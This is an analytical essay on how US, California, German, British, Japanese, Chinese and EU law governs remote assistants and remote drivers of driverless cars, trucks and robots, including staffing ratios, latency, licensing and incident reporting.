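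Driverless trucks have come closer to a federal rule. The BUILD America 250 Act, a large transport-funding bill, would require "all remote assistants, driverless operations dispatchers, and remote drivers" to be in the United States or its territories, as quoted in Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). A House committee approved the bill 62 to 2 in May 2026. The lawyers Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) explain in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* that the full House still had to vote, despite their headline. Any of these bills not passed before Congress's term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

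The truck bill would also require remote drivers to hold a truck licence and count time spent monitoring a truck as driving time. Federal rules allow 11 hours of driving in a shift. Aurora's operators work 12-hour shifts, so the company might have to shorten those shifts, depending on how much of the time counted as monitoring.

Peters and colleagues note that the bill's licensing rule extends to remote assistants who perform certain "covered aspects" of the driving task. Under the engineering standard J3016, no remote assistant would fit that description, because assistants do none of the driving. The bill's drafters seem to have accepted that some help, such as the 2-mph nudge, falls between advice and driving. If the bill became law, the definition of "covered aspects" would determine whether a person who tells a truck to go needs a truck licence.

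### California's rules

On 28 April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles (AVs), which it calls "the most comprehensive AV regulations in the nation" (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The rules define remote assistants and remote drivers almost word for word as J3016 does. Companies must train both groups and tell the DMV about them. Both must be able to immobilise the vehicle and follow instructions from police and firefighters.

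Both also need a valid driving licence, which can be foreign. The DMV confirmed this to the state legislature, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Waymo's staff in the Philippines can therefore keep helping cars in San Francisco. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for at most 11 hours, but remote drivers of cars have no limit, even though California limits taxi drivers to 12 hours in 24.

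California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also applies these requirements to vehicles in commercial service. It requires the company to prove, with insurance, a bond or its own funds, that it can pay if its vehicles cause a collision.

A company that wants to run cars without drivers must also give the DMV a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is not unreasonably dangerous. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the safety case to cover remote help, including its average and maximum latency and the tests the company ran to show that its cars can cope with those delays. The rules set no limit on latency, but Tesla and Aurora, which gave Markey no latency figures, would have to give them to the state before running without drivers in California.

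Since 1 July 2026, companies have also had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, using staff who know the vehicle's situation. This rule responds to failures such as the 53-minute hold during the San Francisco blackout. City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo that day. If all 31 had come in a single hour and each had taken five minutes, Erlang's formula gives about 99 per cent answered within 30 seconds by seven people dedicated to these calls. A company with Waymo's 70 operators on duty could therefore comply at little cost.

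The new reports on stuck cars are less useful for judging remote help. California used to collect "disengagement reports", which counted how often test cars handed back control, and Daw and colleagues relied on those counts. Companies now report "immobilizations" instead, which are only cases where a car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until somebody retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely. A car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then leaves on an operator's advice doesn't count.

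During the blackout, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, but by the company's count people had to retrieve or move only 64 cars. If only those 64 met the definition, the reports would have left out 96 per cent of the long stops, and most of the harm caused by a shortage of operators would be missing from the state's figures.

Police can now also give a company a "notice of noncompliance" when its car breaks a traffic rule. The notice carries no set penalty, according to the committee's overview. If an operator's wrong answer sent a car past a school bus in California, the company would have to forward any notice it received to the DMV, which could choose whether to restrict the company's fleet.

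### How one bill lost its ratio

An early version of State Senator Dave Cortese's bill, SB 1246, would have required remote assistants as well as remote drivers to work in the United States and hold a California licence. It would also have required one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles, according to the California Legislature's *SB 1246*. A later version relaxed this to one for every five, the California Assembly Transportation Committee reported. By July 2026 the bill no longer included a ratio.

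Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained of the bill on 30 September, and it takes effect in July 2028. Remote drivers will have to be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. The summary in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) mentions no such condition for remote assistants, so the law does not restrict Waymo's Philippine staff. It mainly constrains companies that steer their cars remotely, such as Tesla, whose operators are already American.

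The law also requires enough "communications capacity" for the largest number of remote sessions a company might run at once. That seems to refer to bandwidth rather than staff, and a company with plenty of bandwidth could still have too few operators in a blackout.

The law relies more on people at the scene. Companies must dispatch a local technician when emergency officials ask for one. If a car then blocks an emergency vehicle for more than 30 minutes, the company can be fined up to $10,000 per vehicle, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). That limit is long for a car that a remote operator could have freed in one minute.

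### Germany, Britain, Japan and China

Germany has separate rules for advising and driving. Its 2021 law on driverless vehicles requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres the vehicle proposes. The vehicle must refuse any manoeuvre that would endanger people and go to a safe stop instead. As in the school-bus case in Austin, though, it can refuse only if it recognises the danger.

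The German ordinance on remote driving took effect on 1 December 2025 as a five-year trial. It lets a licensed person drive a car on public roads from a control station, with nobody inside the car, in areas approved by the authorities. The remote person is legally the driver and can be liable for a mistake. The vehicle's keeper must pay for injuries regardless of fault, so a victim does not have to prove that the remote driver did anything wrong.

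Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024, a vehicle drives itself only if nobody is monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". A car would fail this test if company staff watched it, ready to brake, but Waymo's practice of waiting for cars to request help seems to meet it. A vehicle with no responsible person on board needs a licensed operator, a company that has to deal with problems during the journey. After a crash, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

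The Act leaves the operator's detailed duties to later regulations, which the government plans to complete in 2027. In 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales advised ministers to prohibit remote driving from abroad, because British police could not easily take action against a driver in another country. That objection is weaker for an adviser, because the adviser's employer in Britain can be held responsible for the advice.

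Japan has allowed driverless services since April 2023. A company needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission and must appoint a supervisor, who may be in the vehicle or at a remote monitoring centre. The supervisor deals with emergencies but is not the driver. The law itself does not limit how many vehicles one supervisor can oversee. In the town of Eiheiji, which had the first such service, one person oversees three slow electric carts on a fixed route. Whoever runs a vehicle for their own benefit is liable for injuries it causes, and the rules make it very hard to avoid paying.

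In December 2023, China's transport ministry issued guidelines that allow fully driverless taxis in approved areas to rely on remote safety staff, with at least one person for every three cars. Yet Pony.ai told investors in 2025 that one assistant could look after 20. Either local governments allow more cars per person, or the company's assistants are not the safety staff that the guidelines count. Liability for crashes depends on local law. In Shenzhen, the owner or manager of a driverless car pays for the damage and can then claim against the manufacturer.

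### The case against ratios and disclosure

The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, criticised an early version of the bill in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* for treating remote drivers and remote assistants alike, although their jobs differ greatly. It called the California licence requirement and the one-to-three ratio arbitrary, and said other states have rejected the licence requirement.

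The objection to the ratio is strong when it comes to cost. This table applies several ratios to Waymo's fleet in February 2026, when it had about 3,000 cars and 400,000 weekly trips, using the illustrative rate of $30 an hour.

| Cars per operator | Operators on duty | Cost per trip |
|---|---|---|
| About 43 (actual) | 70 | $0.88 |
| 20 | 150 | $1.90 |
| 5 | 600 | $7.60 |
| 3 | 1,000 | $12.60 |

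A one-to-three rule would therefore cancel most of the saving from removing a human driver, who would cost about $15 a trip at the same pay rate. Nearly all of the 1,000 operators would be idle nearly all the time.

The California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026) records Cortese's argument that firefighters and police "cannot afford to wait on understaffed remote operators". The blackout proved him right, but a ratio of cars to operators is a poor measure of how long they will wait. Three cars that constantly ask for help can overwhelm an operator who could easily handle 40 that rarely ask. Under a ratio, a company also gets no credit for reducing its cars' requests, which was Waymo's most effective remedy.

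A limit on waiting time would address the actual harm. California already has one for emergency calls and could add one for cars stopped in traffic lanes. But a company can meet such a limit every day until a surge comes. Perhaps the best argument for a staffing ratio is that an inspector can check it in advance by counting desks. A regulator could get the same assurance by requiring a drill, in which a company replays the requests from the blackout and shows how long its operators take to clear them.

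Companies also say that how often operators step in is a trade secret and can't be compared between companies, but these are weaker reasons for not disclosing it. The figures are hard to compare while each company defines a request for itself, but regulators can write a common definition, as NHTSA does for crashes. They can also protect trade secrets by collecting the figures without publishing them.

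The companies could argue, more convincingly, that publishing only the number of requests could make the cars more dangerous. If the public judged cars by how rarely they asked for help, engineers would have a reason to raise the threshold for asking, and the cars would carry on in more cases where they should have stopped. Publishing the share of operators' answers that were wrong and the time that cars spend blocking traffic would not create that incentive. From 2028, SB 1246 will require companies to report immobilizations, obstructions and technicians' response times every quarter, but not operators' errors. The DMV will publish summaries of these reports.

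### Voluntary guidance and an audit

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, a group of vehicle developers that works under SAE, published a best practice on remote assistance in 2023. It builds on J3016's distinction between advice and driving. The law does not require companies to follow it.

TÜV SÜD's 2025 audit checked Waymo's definition of the operator's job, its training and its daily operations against this guidance. An outside audit is better evidence than a company's own description, but the guidance came from the industry and Waymo paid for the audit. The audit was also finished before the wrong answer in Austin, which a review of procedures was unlikely to predict. California's rules offer a more independent check, since the DMV may consult outside experts when it reviews a company's safety case.

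### Robots on pavements and in warehouses

Laws on delivery robots mostly cover size, speed and insurance. In Texas, the company that runs a delivery robot counts as its operator for traffic enforcement, so it is responsible for a remote worker's mistakes. Japan lets small robots use pavements at up to 6 kilometres an hour if their users notify the authorities first. South Korea, where Baemin operates, requires a safety certificate, insurance and safe operation by whoever runs the robot.

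These laws largely let companies decide operators' training, latency and working hours. That is reasonable for a slow, light machine that can usually stop without harm. It is less suitable when a stranger drives the robot through a shared link, as FrodoBots allows, and it is unclear who counts as the operator.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, is more specific about what a remote person can do. It requires mobile machines that work on their own, such as warehouse vehicles, to have a "supervisory function" that allows a remote supervisor only to start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position. The supervisor may do this only when they can see the area where the machine works, directly or through cameras. The machine must alert the supervisor to danger and must not run when the supervisory function is off.

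The permitted commands are narrower than the help that many companies now sell. An operator who steers a robot's arm to finish a pick is doing more than supervising, so the manufacturer would presumably have to design that function as remote control and meet the requirements for an operator's controls. The rule that stops an unsupervised machine is sensible in a warehouse, but a failed connection could halt every robot in the building. The regulation binds manufacturers, and it does not set how many machines one supervisor may watch, which country the supervisor may work from or the minimum training required.

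### Where no rule covers the remote worker

A home robot's remote operator may see inside a family's home and move a heavy machine near children. No American or European law requires such operators to hold a licence, pass a test or undergo a background check. Owners can still sue over injuries, privacy law limits what companies do with recordings, and criminal law covers spying. But these laws mostly help only after harm has occurred, and an owner may struggle to enforce them against a worker in another country.

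For now, owners rely mostly on their contract with the company for protection. 1X promises that its operators will be in the United States, but it can change that policy, and Telexistence's operators in Manila show how strong the financial reason to hire abroad can be.

Product rules could conflict with the privacy protections that companies offer. If a home robot sold in Europe falls under the Machinery Regulation's requirement for autonomous mobile machines, its supervisor must get a complete and accurate view of the robot's movement and surroundings. But 1X lets owners blur people and close off rooms. A manufacturer might meet the requirement and still protect privacy by showing the operator each person's outline and position but not their face, though European regulators would have to accept that view as complete.
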